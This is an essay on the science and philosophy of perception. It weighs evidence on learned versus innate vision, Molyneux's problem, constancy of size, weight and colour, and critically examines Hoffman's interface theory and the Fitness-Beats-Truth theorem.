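In the experiment reported in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024), chicks hatched in darkness and touched either smooth or bumpy objects for 24 hours. They then saw light for the first time. Those that had touched smooth objects approached a smooth-looking one more than the others did, though they had no chance beforehand to learn what smoothness looks like. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*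 (Colombo, 2017) discusses an older experiment by Wayne Hershberger, in which chickens made an assumption about light that would be useful in a farmyard.

Psychologists at the University of Giessen asked people to adjust photographs of fruit until they looked grey. People adjusted the banana past grey to a faint blue, so a truly grey banana must still have looked slightly yellow to them. The overshoot averaged 8 per cent across different fruits, three to five times the smallest difference they could detect. Because people have to learn what colour bananas are, the result suggests that learned knowledge affects how colours look.

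### Berkeley, Purves and Cassirer

George Berkeley set out the classic theory of learned vision in 1709. He argued that nobody can see distance directly, because it is a line that meets the eye end-on and makes a single point in the image however long it is. In his account, a child learns by reaching and walking that certain sensations, such as blur or the strain of turning the eyes inwards, go with nearby things. Eventually the sensation brings the distance to mind at once, as a word brings its meaning. Berkeley said much the same about size and solidity. *Direct and Indirect Haptic Calibration of Visual Size Judgments* restates the idea in modern terms as touch calibrating vision.

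Berkeley thought that the square people see resembles the square they feel no more than the word "square" does. On his view, sight could still be reliable, and a percept could still be accurate in Cohen's sense, which doesn't require resemblance. But his theory makes touch the standard, and touch and sight can disagree. *'See what you feel'* reports that when people hold a sphere and pick its match by eye, they choose one that is too small, whether the options are near or far, though this mismatch doesn't show which sense is wrong.

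Dale Purves, a neuroscientist at Duke University, also thinks that experience gives images their meaning, but he includes the experience of a person's ancestors. On his theory, what a person sees reflects what produced similar images in the past. For example, a line drawn on paper looks longest when it leans 20 to 30 degrees from upright. Catherine Howe and Purves measured real scenes with a laser scanner and found that lines at that tilt in an image tend to come from longer things in the world.

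Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, describe a similar result for tilt. When a line is hard to see, people judge it to be closer to horizontal or vertical than it is. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones, and the strength of people's bias matched the proportions in the photographs.

Purves takes such findings to show that people don't see lines as they are. That is true of individual lines, but an assumption that fits the world's statistics also keeps errors small on average. If most edges in a street are upright, a viewer who can barely see an edge will usually judge its angle more accurately by biasing the estimate towards upright. Purves's evidence therefore better supports a claim about where perceptions come from than a claim that they are inaccurate.

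The philosopher Ernst Cassirer argued against learned perception in 1944, and Pizlo and de Barros have revived his argument. If percepts came from accumulated experience, they argue, there would be no guarantee that a person's house would look the same tomorrow, and guests would probably see it differently from its owner, who has looked at it thousands of times. Since people's percepts are stable and agree with one another, they conclude that the mechanisms must be innate.

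Learning can be more stable than this argument implies. If someone has estimated the usual direction of light by averaging 10,000 scenes, a new scene that is 50 degrees off moves the average by only 0.005 degrees. People who have learned from the same world, such as neighbours who live under the same sun, also agree with each other.

A completely fixed mechanism would misjudge depth as a child grows. The difference between the two eyes' images is proportional to the distance between the eyes, which increases during childhood. If that distance went from 5 to 6 centimetres and the visual system didn't adjust, everything would look 20 per cent too deep. Pizlo and de Barros accept this, and say that development adjusts such parameters while the algorithms stay the same. That is reasonable, but it means that stability depends on both innate rules and learning.

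### Two experiments from 1953

Pizlo and colleagues trace the modern form of the dispute to two papers in successive issues of the same journal. Julian Hochberg and Edward McAlister showed people four line drawings of a transparent cube, each from a different direction. Two looked solid, and the other two looked like flat patterns, such as the regular hexagon with six spokes that a wire cube forms when seen exactly corner-on. The more symmetrical the drawing was on the page, the less likely people were to see a cube. Hochberg and McAlister suggested that people see whichever interpretation takes the least information to describe. This idea came from Gestalt psychology, whose founders thought the brain organises images by innate principles.

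Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell studied how people see the shadows of wire figures. The shadow of a stationary figure often looks flat, but when the figure turns, people watching only the shadow see a solid object. Wallach came to suspect that this effect gives people their early experience of solid things and that they later apply what they learned to still images.

Pizlo and colleagues think both papers show built-in constraints at work, symmetry in the first and rigidity in the second. They write that learning is now known not to be involved, and that the visual system always looks for a rigid object behind a set of changing images. The two experiments can't support claims that strong, because they showed only which interpretation adults prefer. An adult could have been born with a preference for rigid objects or learned it in infancy. To find out which, experimenters have to change people's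 experience or test people who have had none.

### Teaching people a new cue

The shadow of a turning wire cube, like the Spinning Dancer, can seem to turn either way. Wallach and O'Connell's shadows are therefore suited to testing whether an arbitrary signal can come to determine which way the cube seems to turn. In 2006 Benjamin Backus and his colleagues ran this test with moving images of the same kind.

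On training trials, experimenters made the direction of a turning cube clear by adding information that people already rely on, such as a difference between the two eyes' images. They also paired each direction with a signal that normally has nothing to do with it. For example, a cube in one part of the screen always turned one way, and a cube in another part turned the other way. On test trials they removed the reliable information, and the cube's position now influenced which way people saw it turn. Researchers call this cue recruitment and regard it as a form of classical conditioning, in which position plays the role of Pavlov's bell.

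According to the 2014 study *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli*, researchers have since trained people to use cues such as surface texture, the colour of the lighting and their own movements. It adds that position and direction of travel usually have stronger effects than an object's shape. In 2010, *Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals* reported that sounds, spots and swirling dots did not influence the perceived rotation after training. The 2014 study got external signals like these to work by training people on stimuli that carried little information. People may learn a new cue more readily when the old ones leave them uncertain.

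These experiments show that learning can change how a figure looks, as Berkeley thought, but they are weaker evidence about shape because both interpretations that people choose between are rigid cubes. Pizlo could accept every result and say that learning selects between two solutions that his constraints already produce.

People who see an ellipse usually take it for a circle tilted in depth, which amounts to assuming that shapes are regular. In an experiment that Seriès and Seitz review, David Knill showed people many irregular ellipses. The participants gradually relied less on the outline and more on the difference between the two eyes' images when they judged tilt. So experience can weaken an assumption of regularity, though it doesn't follow that experience created it.

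Experience may have less effect on how people detect mirror symmetry. In *The influence of familiarity on symmetry perception*, Dao, Alp and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 25 people who looked at patterns made of silhouettes. The brain's response to symmetry was weakest when the silhouettes were intact animals and strongest when they were meaningless shapes. But when 14 people had to detect symmetry in brief displays, the time they needed did not differ significantly between intact animals and the other shapes.

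### Where the light comes from

A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, but looks like a dent when turned upside down. Either image could come from a bump or a dent, depending on whether the light is above or below, so people must be assuming that light comes from overhead.

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tried to use touch to change the direction from which people assume light comes. They worked out each person's assumed direction from which discs the person saw as bumps. Then they let people feel the discs with a device that pushes back against the finger. The felt shapes matched the images as if lit from 30 degrees to one side of the assumed direction, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. Afterwards, people judged discs by sight alone as if the light had moved towards the new direction. The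 change also affected how light or dark a different figure looked, though the training had not involved lightness.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, then asked whether touch has a special role in training vision, as Berkeley's theory implies. Eleven people trained by looking with one eye and touching. Eleven others did the same but also had depth information from both eyes throughout. The second group learned much less despite having more information, and showed a significant change only in the last test on the second day. Ten more people trained without touch. They followed a moving dot, and a disc appeared in depth only while the dot was on it, which copied the timing of touch. They learned as much as the first group.

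Adams and colleagues explain this by the order of events. People who saw a bump and then felt or saw a dent had to correct a mistake. People who had full depth information from the start never made the mistake, so they had little to learn from. Touch is useful for learning in everyday life because people usually see an object before they pick it up. But sight can also provide the correction, and Berkeley was wrong if he thought only touch could.

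Fourteen people returned for more tests over the following week, and much of the change remained, even though they had spent their days under ordinary overhead light. They seem to have learned something about the laboratory rather than about light in general. *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* found that people can hold two assumptions at once. After a few hours of training, they took red light to come from roughly overhead and green light from a direction 10 degrees away. This counts against Cassirer's worry about unstable percepts, because new experience did not erase the old assumption.

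The training has limits. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that people's judgments of shape shifted towards the new light direction, but their rapid search for an odd disc in a display still relied on the old one. The difference between searching among bumps and searching among dents did shrink, which suggests that training had weakened a separate assumption, that things bulge outwards. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* reports that feeling a surface could override how its shape looked, but only locally.

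These studies also do not show that people learn the overhead assumption in the first place. Colombo distinguishes two kinds of innate trait, those that develop the same way in any environment and those that no psychological process of learning can explain. Adams's experiments rule out the first kind by showing that the human assumption is not rigid. As for the second, Colombo thinks a general ability to pick up regularities would be enough to produce the assumption. He cites a study of children aged 4 to 12 in which younger children mostly assumed that things bulge outwards, and the assumption about light gained influence only later. The evidence from chickens suggests that the assumption may be more innate in them than in people.

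### Children who see for the first time

In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight if he suddenly gained it. Locke and Berkeley both thought not. Few people have been in that position, because doctors in rich countries treat babies' cataracts early.

Project Prakash, a charitable and scientific programme led by Pawan Sinha, treats blind children in India. Richard Held, Sinha and their colleagues tested five of its patients, aged 8 to 17, within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye. Before surgery, none could make out shapes. The tests used 20 pairs of solid toy shapes, large enough for the children to see with their blurred vision. Each child felt or saw one shape, then tried to pick it out from a pair. The children were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92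 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and had to pick it out by sight, they were right 58 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The team retested three of the children with new shapes, two within about a week and one after nearly five months. Their scores on matching touch to sight had risen to about 80 per cent without any training. This favours Locke and Berkeley, though such fast learning suggests that the connections between the senses were already largely in place.

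*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* describes the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that the children may not have seen solid shapes at all. A child can match one picture of a block to another by counting lines, but testing whether a seen cube matches a felt cube requires someone who sees a cube. A child could therefore fail the test because of poor vision. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* raises the opposite difficulty, that a child who succeeded might have reasoned out the answer without recognising the shape.

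Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested two boys in Ethiopia, aged 11 and 13, who had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each matched a block he had touched to one he could see on nine trials out of ten, though neither could yet combine the two eyes' images to see depth. Their success need not contradict the earlier study, because by then they had had as much practice at seeing as one of the Indian children had before improving. The chicks' success without any such practice is the best evidence for an innate link between touch and sight, though only for texture and only in chicks.

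Molyneux's question is about the link between sight and touch, so the answer is weak evidence about whether vision is accurate. A boy who has just gained his sight might see a cube exactly as it is and not know that it is the thing he used to call a cube.

### Size and distance

People can see an object's size accurately only if they take account of its distance. In 1941 Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring showed people discs at distances from 3 to 37 metres. Each disc filled a visual angle of one degree, so the nearest was about 5 centimetres across and the farthest about 64. The viewers adjusted a nearby disc until it looked the same size. With ordinary viewing, they came close to the true sizes. When they looked through a small hole and the experimenters hid the surroundings, which reduced the information about distance, their settings moved towards a single size for all the discs.

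The same correction can produce errors in pictures. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines, and the bar nearer the point where the lines meet looks longer. *Study of Geometric Illusory Visual Perception* describes the usual explanation that the lines look like a road running into the distance, so the visual system enlarges the bar that seems farther away.

If people learned this from years of looking at roads, newly sighted children should not see the illusion. But Maimon and colleagues found that the two boys saw it within days of surgery. The Müller-Lyer illusion, another illusion of length, makes a line look longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads on its ends point. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that it is stronger in children born with poor sight than in other children, and weaker in older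 children than in younger ones, so experience seems to reduce it. Purves can reply that the relevant experience is that of our ancestors, but then tests on children can hardly count against the theory.

Distance is harder to judge the farther away a thing is. If a viewer with eyes 1.5 metres above the floor judges distance by the angle down to a point on it, and underestimates that angle by one degree, a point three metres away will seem about 4 per cent too far and one 12 metres away about 16 per cent too far.

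In 1992 Jack Loomis and colleagues asked people to look at a target on the ground and then walk to it with their eyes shut. They walked to about the right place for targets up to 12 metres away. But when the same team asked people to match a gap running away from them to a gap running across their view, the gap running away had to be much longer for the two to look equal, and more so at greater distances.

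These results bear on the claim that people see only shape accurately. Loomis's walkers were accurate about a target's distance, while people in the matching task misjudged proportions on the same kind of ground. Pizlo could answer that gaps on the ground are not symmetrical objects, and that people may have calibrated their walking by practice without seeing the distance correctly. Both replies have some merit, but the second would also weaken his own argument that successful action shows accurate perception.

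### Weight

People can get some information about an object's weight by watching someone else lift it. Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm showed in 1981 that people can judge how heavy a box is from the lifter's movements, even when they see only a few bright patches on the lifter's body in the dark.

Even lifting an object doesn't guarantee an accurate percept of its weight. If two boxes weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, even after the lifter knows their weights are equal. Lifters adjust their grip to the real weight within a few lifts, but the percept doesn't reflect this information. Randall Flanagan and colleagues had people practise for days with small objects that were heavy and large ones that were light, and the illusion shrank and eventually reversed. People seem to feel weight partly by comparison with what they have learned to expect from size.

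Qin Zhu and Geoffrey Bingham found that people can throw balls of different sizes equally well when the balls feel equally heavy. They concluded that the "illusion" is a correct perception of what is good to throw. If so, whether to call the percept accurate depends, as it did for the dragonflies, on whether it represents weight or suitability for throwing. The reversal after practice is hard to reconcile with this view, since practice with odd boxes did not change which balls fly well.

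### Colour

Philosophers disagree about what a percept of colour should match. Physicalists, such as Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, hold that an object's colour is a physical property, the kind of reflectance its surface has. Reflectance is the fraction of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. On the dispositional view, which descends from Locke, being yellow is a power to look yellow to normal viewers in normal conditions. Cohen defends a related view, that colours are relations between things and perceivers. Eliminativists, such as C. L. Hardin, hold that nothing is coloured and that all percepts of colour are mistaken.

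Whether people see the grey banana accurately depends on the theory of colour. A physicalist will say that they see it wrongly, because it has the reflectance of a grey object. The case is harder for a dispositionalist, because the people in Giessen were normal viewers in reasonable conditions and the banana looked yellowish to them. Either the picture really was yellowish, or remembering bananas must count as an abnormal condition. An eliminativist will say that a viewer who saw it as grey would be wrong too.

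Experiments on colour constancy measure how stable a surface's perceived colour is when the light changes, from 0 per cent, when it changes as much as the light does, to 100 per cent, when it doesn't change at all. James Kraft and David Brainard (1999) put a test patch in a box with real objects and changed the lighting. Constancy was a little over 80 per cent. It fell to about 50 per cent when they made the area immediately around the patch reflect the same light to the eye under both lamps.

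People perceive lightness, the scale from black to white, in a similar way. A well-known picture shows a chequerboard partly in shadow, where a light square inside the shadow sends the eye the same amount of light as a dark square outside it. The square in shadow looks much lighter, which is correct for the board in the picture. This correction relies on the same kind of assumption as shape perception. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* describes a picture of a surface that looks slightly darker one way up than the other, because people assume that strong light from above falls on the side facing upwards.

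Colour constancy fits physicalism best, since the colour we see follows the surface's reflectance even when the light reaching the eye changes. But it doesn't refute the other views. A surface's power to look yellow could be just as stable, and an eliminativist can say that people make the same mistake throughout the day. Physicalism also has a problem, because people with normal colour vision disagree about which light is pure green, with neither blue nor yellow in it. Their choices range from about 490 to 520 nanometres, and nothing in the physics makes one of them right.

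### Whether shape stands alone

These comparisons contradict the claim that people see only shape accurately. In good conditions, people match sizes nearly correctly, walk to the right spot on the floor, and see a surface as having much the same colour when the lighting changes. In the experiments most favourable to shape, the typical error in an object's proportions was 11 to 23 per cent, and objects seen with both eyes often looked flatter with distance. These figures have no common unit, so they cannot show that shape is the property people see least accurately. But there is no sign that people see shape much more accurately than the other properties.

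Pizlo can still defend a narrower claim, that symmetry can fix or nearly fix an object's proportions from a single image, but not its size or reflectance. Accuracy is also easier to define for shape than for colour. People can settle a carton's proportions with a ruler, but two people with a spectrometer may still disagree about whether a light is pure green. Size and distance share this advantage with shape, since people can measure them with a ruler too.

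## Evolutionary models in which accuracy loses

People see many properties of things well enough to act on them, and vision scientists usually credit evolution. On this account, our ancestors who saw cliffs, fruit and predators more accurately left more descendants, so accurate vision spread. Marr and Palmer both reasoned this way. Hoffman and colleagues also quote the biologist Robert Trivers, who thinks that our senses give us "a detailed and accurate view of reality". The psychologists Wilson Geisler and Randy Diehl plainly stated the premise that estimates nearer the truth are generally more useful than estimates far from it.

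Marr thought human vision represents the world accurately, but he made an exception for simple animals. He thought a housefly relies on a few visual triggers, which sometimes make it chase a falling leaf. Hoffman and colleagues ask why the exception shouldn't extend to humans, since evolution produced both.

### What selection rewards

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring. The payoff an animal gets from something depends on the state of the world, the kind of animal, its condition and what it is doing. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala, poison a hungry person, and offer nothing to either when it is full and looking for a mate. If we hold the kind of animal, its condition and its activity fixed, we get a payoff function, which assigns a value to each state of the world.

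Hoffman and colleagues argue that selection can act on perception only through fitness payoffs. Male jewel beetles look for females by their glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases. This worked until people threw away beer bottles with the same look, and the males swarmed the bottles and ignored the females. Selection had never rewarded the beetles for seeing more than gloss, dimples and the right shade of brown.

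### A quick look against a slow one

Examples like the beetle show that selection sometimes settles for a crude trick. To find out when accurate perception would lose, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, ran evolutionary games, in which strategies compete for payoffs and the winners multiply. If a strategy makes up a share *x* of the population and earns *f* on average, while the whole population earns φ, its share changes at the rate

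d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − φ)

In the simplest game, two animals each choose one of three territories, which hold between 1 and 100 units of food. An animal with the Truth strategy sees the exact amounts. An animal with the Simple strategy sees a territory as green if its food exceeds a threshold and as red otherwise, and it takes a green one if it can. Because seeing less takes less time, the Simple animal always chooses before the Truth animal. It also uses less energy on perception, which the game measures in bits of information.

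Simple drives Truth to extinction for most thresholds, and its head start is enough to do this even before subtracting the energy each strategy uses. Take a threshold of 58, which is close to the best value. Against Truth, Simple earns an average of 70 and another Truth earns 63, so a few Simples in a population of Truths do better than their neighbours. Against Simple, Truth earns 55 and another Simple earns 59, so a few Truths in a population of Simples do worse than theirs.

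Simple's two colours still follow the order of the quantities, since every green territory has more food than any red one. In the game, a quick, coarse look beats a slow, exact one, and few defenders of accurate perception would deny that this can happen.

### When the middle amount is best

In that game, more food was always better. But more of a resource is often not better, since too little water or salt kills, and so does too much. The interface theory depends on payoffs of this kind, which are highest at an intermediate amount.

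Justin Mark simulated the can-collecting robots, which earn most from a square with five cans and nothing from an empty or full one, and let their colour vision evolve along with their behaviour. Eleven genes in each robot determined whether it saw red or green for each number of cans from 0 to 10, which allows 2,048 ways of seeing. The first generation had random genes and foraged badly. After 500 generations, the skilled foragers all saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and 2 to 8 cans as the other. Some saw the good squares as red and others saw them as green, which made no difference.

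The payoffs explain why. If all numbers of cans are equally common, a square with 2 to 8 cans is worth 6.6 points on average, and one with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans is worth 0.5. A robot that grouped squares by amount instead, with 0 to 5 cans red and 6 to 10 green, would find 4.8 points in the average red square and 3.8 in the average green one. Its colours would be nearly useless for deciding where to go. (Hoffman and colleagues write that the two colours would have the same expected payoff, which is slightly off because there are six red quantities and five green.)

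A robot with only two percepts must group many quantities together, and it does best by grouping those with similar payoffs. If payoffs rose steadily with the number of cans, grouping by payoff would give the same colours as grouping by amount. The conflict between accuracy and payoff also disappears if the robot has eleven percepts, because it can then see exactly how many cans there are and remember the payoff for each number.

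Mark and colleagues tested this last possibility too. They made the payoff a bell-shaped curve peaking at 50 units and set three strategies against each other. Truth distinguishes all 100 quantities. The other two group the quantities into three colours. One groups them in order, and the other groups them by payoff, so moderately low and moderately high quantities get the same colour. The table gives each strategy's average payoff when it competes against the one that groups by payoff.

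| Strategy | Information is free | Information costs Truth 10% of its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (100 percepts) | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Three colours, grouped by payoff | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Three colours, grouped in order | 59.1 | 58.7 |

Grouping by payoff beats grouping in order at either deduction for information, because both strategies lose the same small amount. The truth strategy beats both when nothing is deducted, and it loses to grouping by payoff once its deduction exceeds about 4.3 per cent of its payoff. In 2015 Hoffman and colleagues wrote that accurate strategies have a chance only when payoffs rise or fall steadily with the quantity. The results in the left-hand column contradict this. Mark and colleagues had already made the more careful claim that selection can drive the truth strategy to extinction but does not always do so.

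The model penalizes each strategy both for what it sees and for what it remembers about payoffs. More than three-quarters of Truth's penalty is for memory, because Truth has to store a separate payoff for each of the 100 quantities. An animal that knew only that about 50 was best and that payoffs fell off on both sides would make nearly the same choices while remembering far less.

### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

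Because simulations cover only the cases someone runs, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues sought a general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. In their model, an animal receives signals from the world and has to choose among them, as it might choose between two foods by smell. Its fixed sensory system determines how likely each state of the world is to produce each signal. The animal also knows how common each state is and what each is worth to it.

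Two strategies use this knowledge differently. The Truth strategy finds the state most likely to have caused each signal, looks up that state's payoff, and picks the signal with the highest payoff. The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible states for each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two signals. Foods B and C are each three times as common as food A, but A is by far the most nourishing. Food B produces signal 1 three-quarters of the time and signal 2 otherwise, while foods A and C produce signal 2 three-quarters of the time and signal 1 otherwise. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each food given each signal.

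| Food | How common | Payoff | Probability after signal 1 | Probability after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Average payoff | | | 5 | 6.6 |

After signal 2, for instance, the average payoff is 20/5 + 4/5 + 9/5 = 6.6. Truth interprets signal 1 as B, worth 4, and signal 2 as C, worth 3, so it chooses signal 1 and earns 5 on average. Fitness-only chooses signal 2 and earns 6.6. Choosing between the signals at random would earn 5.8 on average, more than Truth earns.

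The numbers are right, but the outcome depends on food A being exceptionally good. If A were worth 7, both signals would average 4, and if it were worth less, the two strategies would agree. Truth does worse only because it leaves out a one-in-five chance of something very valuable.

The theorem says how often the two strategies part company. Over all possible payoff functions and all ways of distributing probability over the states, the chance that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

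(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of signals. This is one half for 5 signals, 80 per cent for 11 and 98 per cent for 101. With two signals, as in the example, the formula is negative and guarantees nothing.

Half of the proof is true by definition. Fitness-only picks the signal with the highest average payoff, so no strategy with the same signals can do better on average. The other half estimates, by counting, how often the two strategies would pick the same signal. Prakash and colleagues divide the *n* ways of agreeing by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of different signals. This is odd because a pair of different signals is never a case of agreement. If the two choices were independent, the chance of agreement would be 1/*n*, which is lower than their estimate, so the published bound would be cautious.

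The choices made by Truth and Fitness-only are related, because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. Suppose a robot counts cans but is often off by one, so that when it counts four there are really four half the time, and three or five a quarter of the time each. Under Mark's payoffs, the likeliest states for counts of one to five are worth 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10 points, and the average payoffs are 1.25, 3.25, 6, 8.5 and 9.5. Both sets of payoffs rank the counts in the same order. The rankings also match for counts of five to nine, so the two strategies would make identical choices. Whenever nearby states have similar payoffs and the senses are fairly reliable, the payoff of the likeliest state is a good guide to the average payoff. Prakash and colleagues get frequent disagreement between the strategies by letting payoffs jump arbitrarily from one state to the next.

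### What the losing strategy throws away

Under Bayesian decision theory, people should weigh every possibility by its probability and its consequences, as Fitness-only does but Truth does not. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient probably has indigestion but has a one-in-five chance of a heart attack. A doctor following Truth would send the patient home with an antacid, even if those beliefs were accurate. The theorem therefore compares Fitness-only, a good way of acting on information, with Truth, which despite its name is a bad way of acting on the same information.

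Prakash and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that Bayesian models sometimes choose the average of the possibilities instead of the most likely one, depending on how the modeller penalises errors. They use the most likely state because it has the best chance of being true, and because it matches the standard idea that vision recovers the scene that most probably caused an image. They also distinguish a penalty for errors, which depends on the observer's estimate, from a payoff, which depends on the state of the world regardless of the estimate.

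They have another point in their favour, which is that people see only one interpretation at a time. A viewer who sees the Spinning Dancer turn clockwise has no sense of a 50 per cent chance that she is turning anticlockwise. If perception delivers a single interpretation and discards the rest, an animal that acts on its percepts might be in the same position as the Truth strategy.

An animal using the Truth strategy could still learn from experience to choose correctly, without changing what it sees. If it sees food C every time it gets signal 2, it will find, after enough meals, that what looks like C yields 6.6 on average and what looks like B yields 5. Truth fails in the example because it assigns each percept the payoff of the food perceived and ignores the payoffs of past meals.

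The theorem shows that an animal can choose well without identifying anything. Evolution could build in a preference for signal 2, and the animal would need no idea of A, B or C. That weakens Pizlo's coffee-maker argument, but it is not evidence that accurate perception is a handicap.

### How many payoff functions keep the world's structure

The can robots lose the order of the quantities because the payoffs don't follow that order. Edelman, by contrast, expects selection to favour percepts that are accurate about relations, such as which of two things is larger. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* contains four theorems on whether payoffs preserve such relations, each based on counting payoff functions.

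Suppose the world has *n* states and there are *m* possible payoffs. Each state can have any of the payoffs, so there are *m*ⁿ payoff functions. Hoffman's group leave out functions that never reach the highest payoff, which leaves *m*ⁿ − (*m* − 1)ⁿ. They then calculate the fraction of these functions that preserve a given structure.

The first theorem is about order. The number of functions that keep the states in order, or exactly reverse them, is

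2(*n* + *m* − 2)! / [(*n* − 1)!(*m* − 1)!]

With five states and five payoffs, 140 of the 2,101 functions qualify, or about 7 per cent. With eleven states and eleven payoffs, as in the world of the cans, about 370,000 of 185 billion qualify, or two in a million. The proportion approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow.

Two more theorems concern groups, which are sets of changes that can follow one another, such as rearrangements of objects or turns of a dial. One example is the twelve turns that move a clock hand by a whole number of hours. A payoff function preserves this group if the payoff for two turns in succession is the sum of their separate payoffs, added on a scale that wraps round like a clock. With twelve possible payoffs, only 12 of 5.8 trillion functions do this.

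It is hard to see why anyone would expect payoff functions to preserve structure, or what follows when they don't. A payoff function can fail to preserve a structure and still reward animals that perceive it. Suppose a lock opens at a quarter turn. An eighth of a turn achieves nothing, but two of them open the door, so the payoffs do not add up as the turns do. Yet someone who did not grasp how turns add up would have trouble with the lock.

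The fourth theorem concerns events, the sets of states to which one can assign probabilities. A payoff function fails here if it gives different payoffs to states that no event separates. If every set of states counts as an event, every payoff function passes. Failure is an odd reason to conclude that perception tuned to payoffs would miss something, because it means that payoffs differ between states that the events don't separate.

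All four results treat every payoff function as equally likely. Hoffman's group defends this as the standard unbiased choice and doubts that anyone can justify a different one from the logic of natural selection. But the way bodies respond to what they consume gives a reason to choose differently. An animal that does well on 50 grams of some food will do almost as well on 51. Under equal weighting, the payoff for 51 grams is unrelated to the payoff for 50.

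Equal weighting also makes Hoffman and colleagues' favourite example very rare. The need for a steady internal state usually produces a payoff function with a single peak, which rises to its best value and then falls. Of the 185 billion functions in the can world, only about 30 million, or one in 6,000, have a single peak. If such functions are common in nature, as they rightly insist, then natural payoff functions are not a random draw from the full set. A single-peaked function also preserves the order of quantities up to the peak and reverses it afterwards, so the order would be useful to an animal that could tell which side of the peak it was on.

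Another objection is that payoffs might approximately preserve the world's structure. Hoffman's group reply that any function close to preserving one structure is also close to preserving countless others that the world doesn't have, so nothing makes selection favor the real one. This reply works if the objection rests on closeness alone, but it is weaker against the view that payoffs vary smoothly because physical quantities do, since the payoffs would then have those quantities in common.

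### Shape as a code

In *Natural Selection and Shape Perception*, Singh and Hoffman apply the interface theory to shape. In an ordinary Bayesian model of vision, the set of possible three-dimensional scenes contains the interpretations a viewer chooses among and is also assumed to contain the real scene. Singh and Hoffman instead place the world outside this set and assume nothing about whether it resembles the interpretations. A perceived shape is then "an effective code for fitness", a compact summary of what a person could do with an object and what would come of it.

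Singh and Hoffman need to explain how people handle objects they know so little about. They propose a loop in which a percept leads to a decision, the decision to an action, the action to a change in the world, and the change to a new percept. People never find out what the action did to the world in itself, but they can learn which percept follows which action. Someone who gives a carton a quarter turn sees its long side swing round to face them, and will expect this next time. Singh and Hoffman compare this to using a computer desktop with a picture of a bookshelf, where a user can slide a book-shaped icon into a gap although the file has no shape.

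Singh and Hoffman's best evidence is the way people divide objects into parts. A V seems to have two limbs, while a U may look like one bent piece. But a V can be gradually bent into a U, and no fact about the object determines where two parts become one. The division is still useful, because someone who sees a cat as a body with legs and a tail can recognise it asleep or standing. They conclude that the visual system imposes parts on objects. That may be so, but proportions are different, because we can measure them with a ruler and have no instrument for counting the parts of a U.

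Pizlo's demand that the theory exempt shape rests on symmetry. Hoffman's group quote his claim about symmetry beside their theorem on rearrangements, and conclude that people do not perceive symmetry veridically. But the theorem doesn't apply to his argument, because it concerns the group of all possible rearrangements of *n* things, which for ten things has over 3.6 million members. The group for a chair's mirror symmetry has two, which are leaving everything in place and swapping left and right. Pizlo's case also rests on projective geometry and on how many objects are symmetrical, and counting payoff functions affects neither. The interface theorists can fairly ask him why selection would have built a visual system that uses the geometry. He answers that people need accurate predictions, but the interface theorists reject that premise.

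Taken simply, the idea that shape is a payoff code predicts that objects with the same payoff should look alike. If all that mattered about a box was whether it fitted on a shelf 18 centimetres deep, two percepts would do, one for boxes that fit and one for boxes that stick out. A carton that stuck out would look just like a plank a metre long. People see far more than this, which Singh and Hoffman explain by saying that the code has to serve for turning, lifting, storing and everything else a person might do. But such a code would need to distinguish boxes of different proportions, and it would begin to look very much like a representation of shape. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* accordingly treats both the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem and the 2020 theorems as results about organisms with a single task.

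Hoffman and colleagues can still deny that such a code resembles the world. In their view, rulers and the numbers on them belong to the interface too, so an observer who matches the carton correctly shows only that two percepts agree. No measurement could refute this, and for the same reason the theory has no bearing on most shape experiments. Pizlo and Yu disagree about whether objects look flatter at two metres than they are when measured with a ruler. An experiment could still settle this disagreement even if the object and the ruler were both icons.

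### Whether the argument defeats itself

The case for the interface theory begins with evolution, which biologists learned about by looking at finches, fossils and DNA. If these are icons that do not resemble anything real, it is unclear why anyone should trust the biologists' conclusions. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's argument is self-defeating. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, makes the same charge and adds that Hoffman misunderstands evolutionary theory. A 2015 Psychonomic Society commentary, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, objects that the theory ends in solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own mind.

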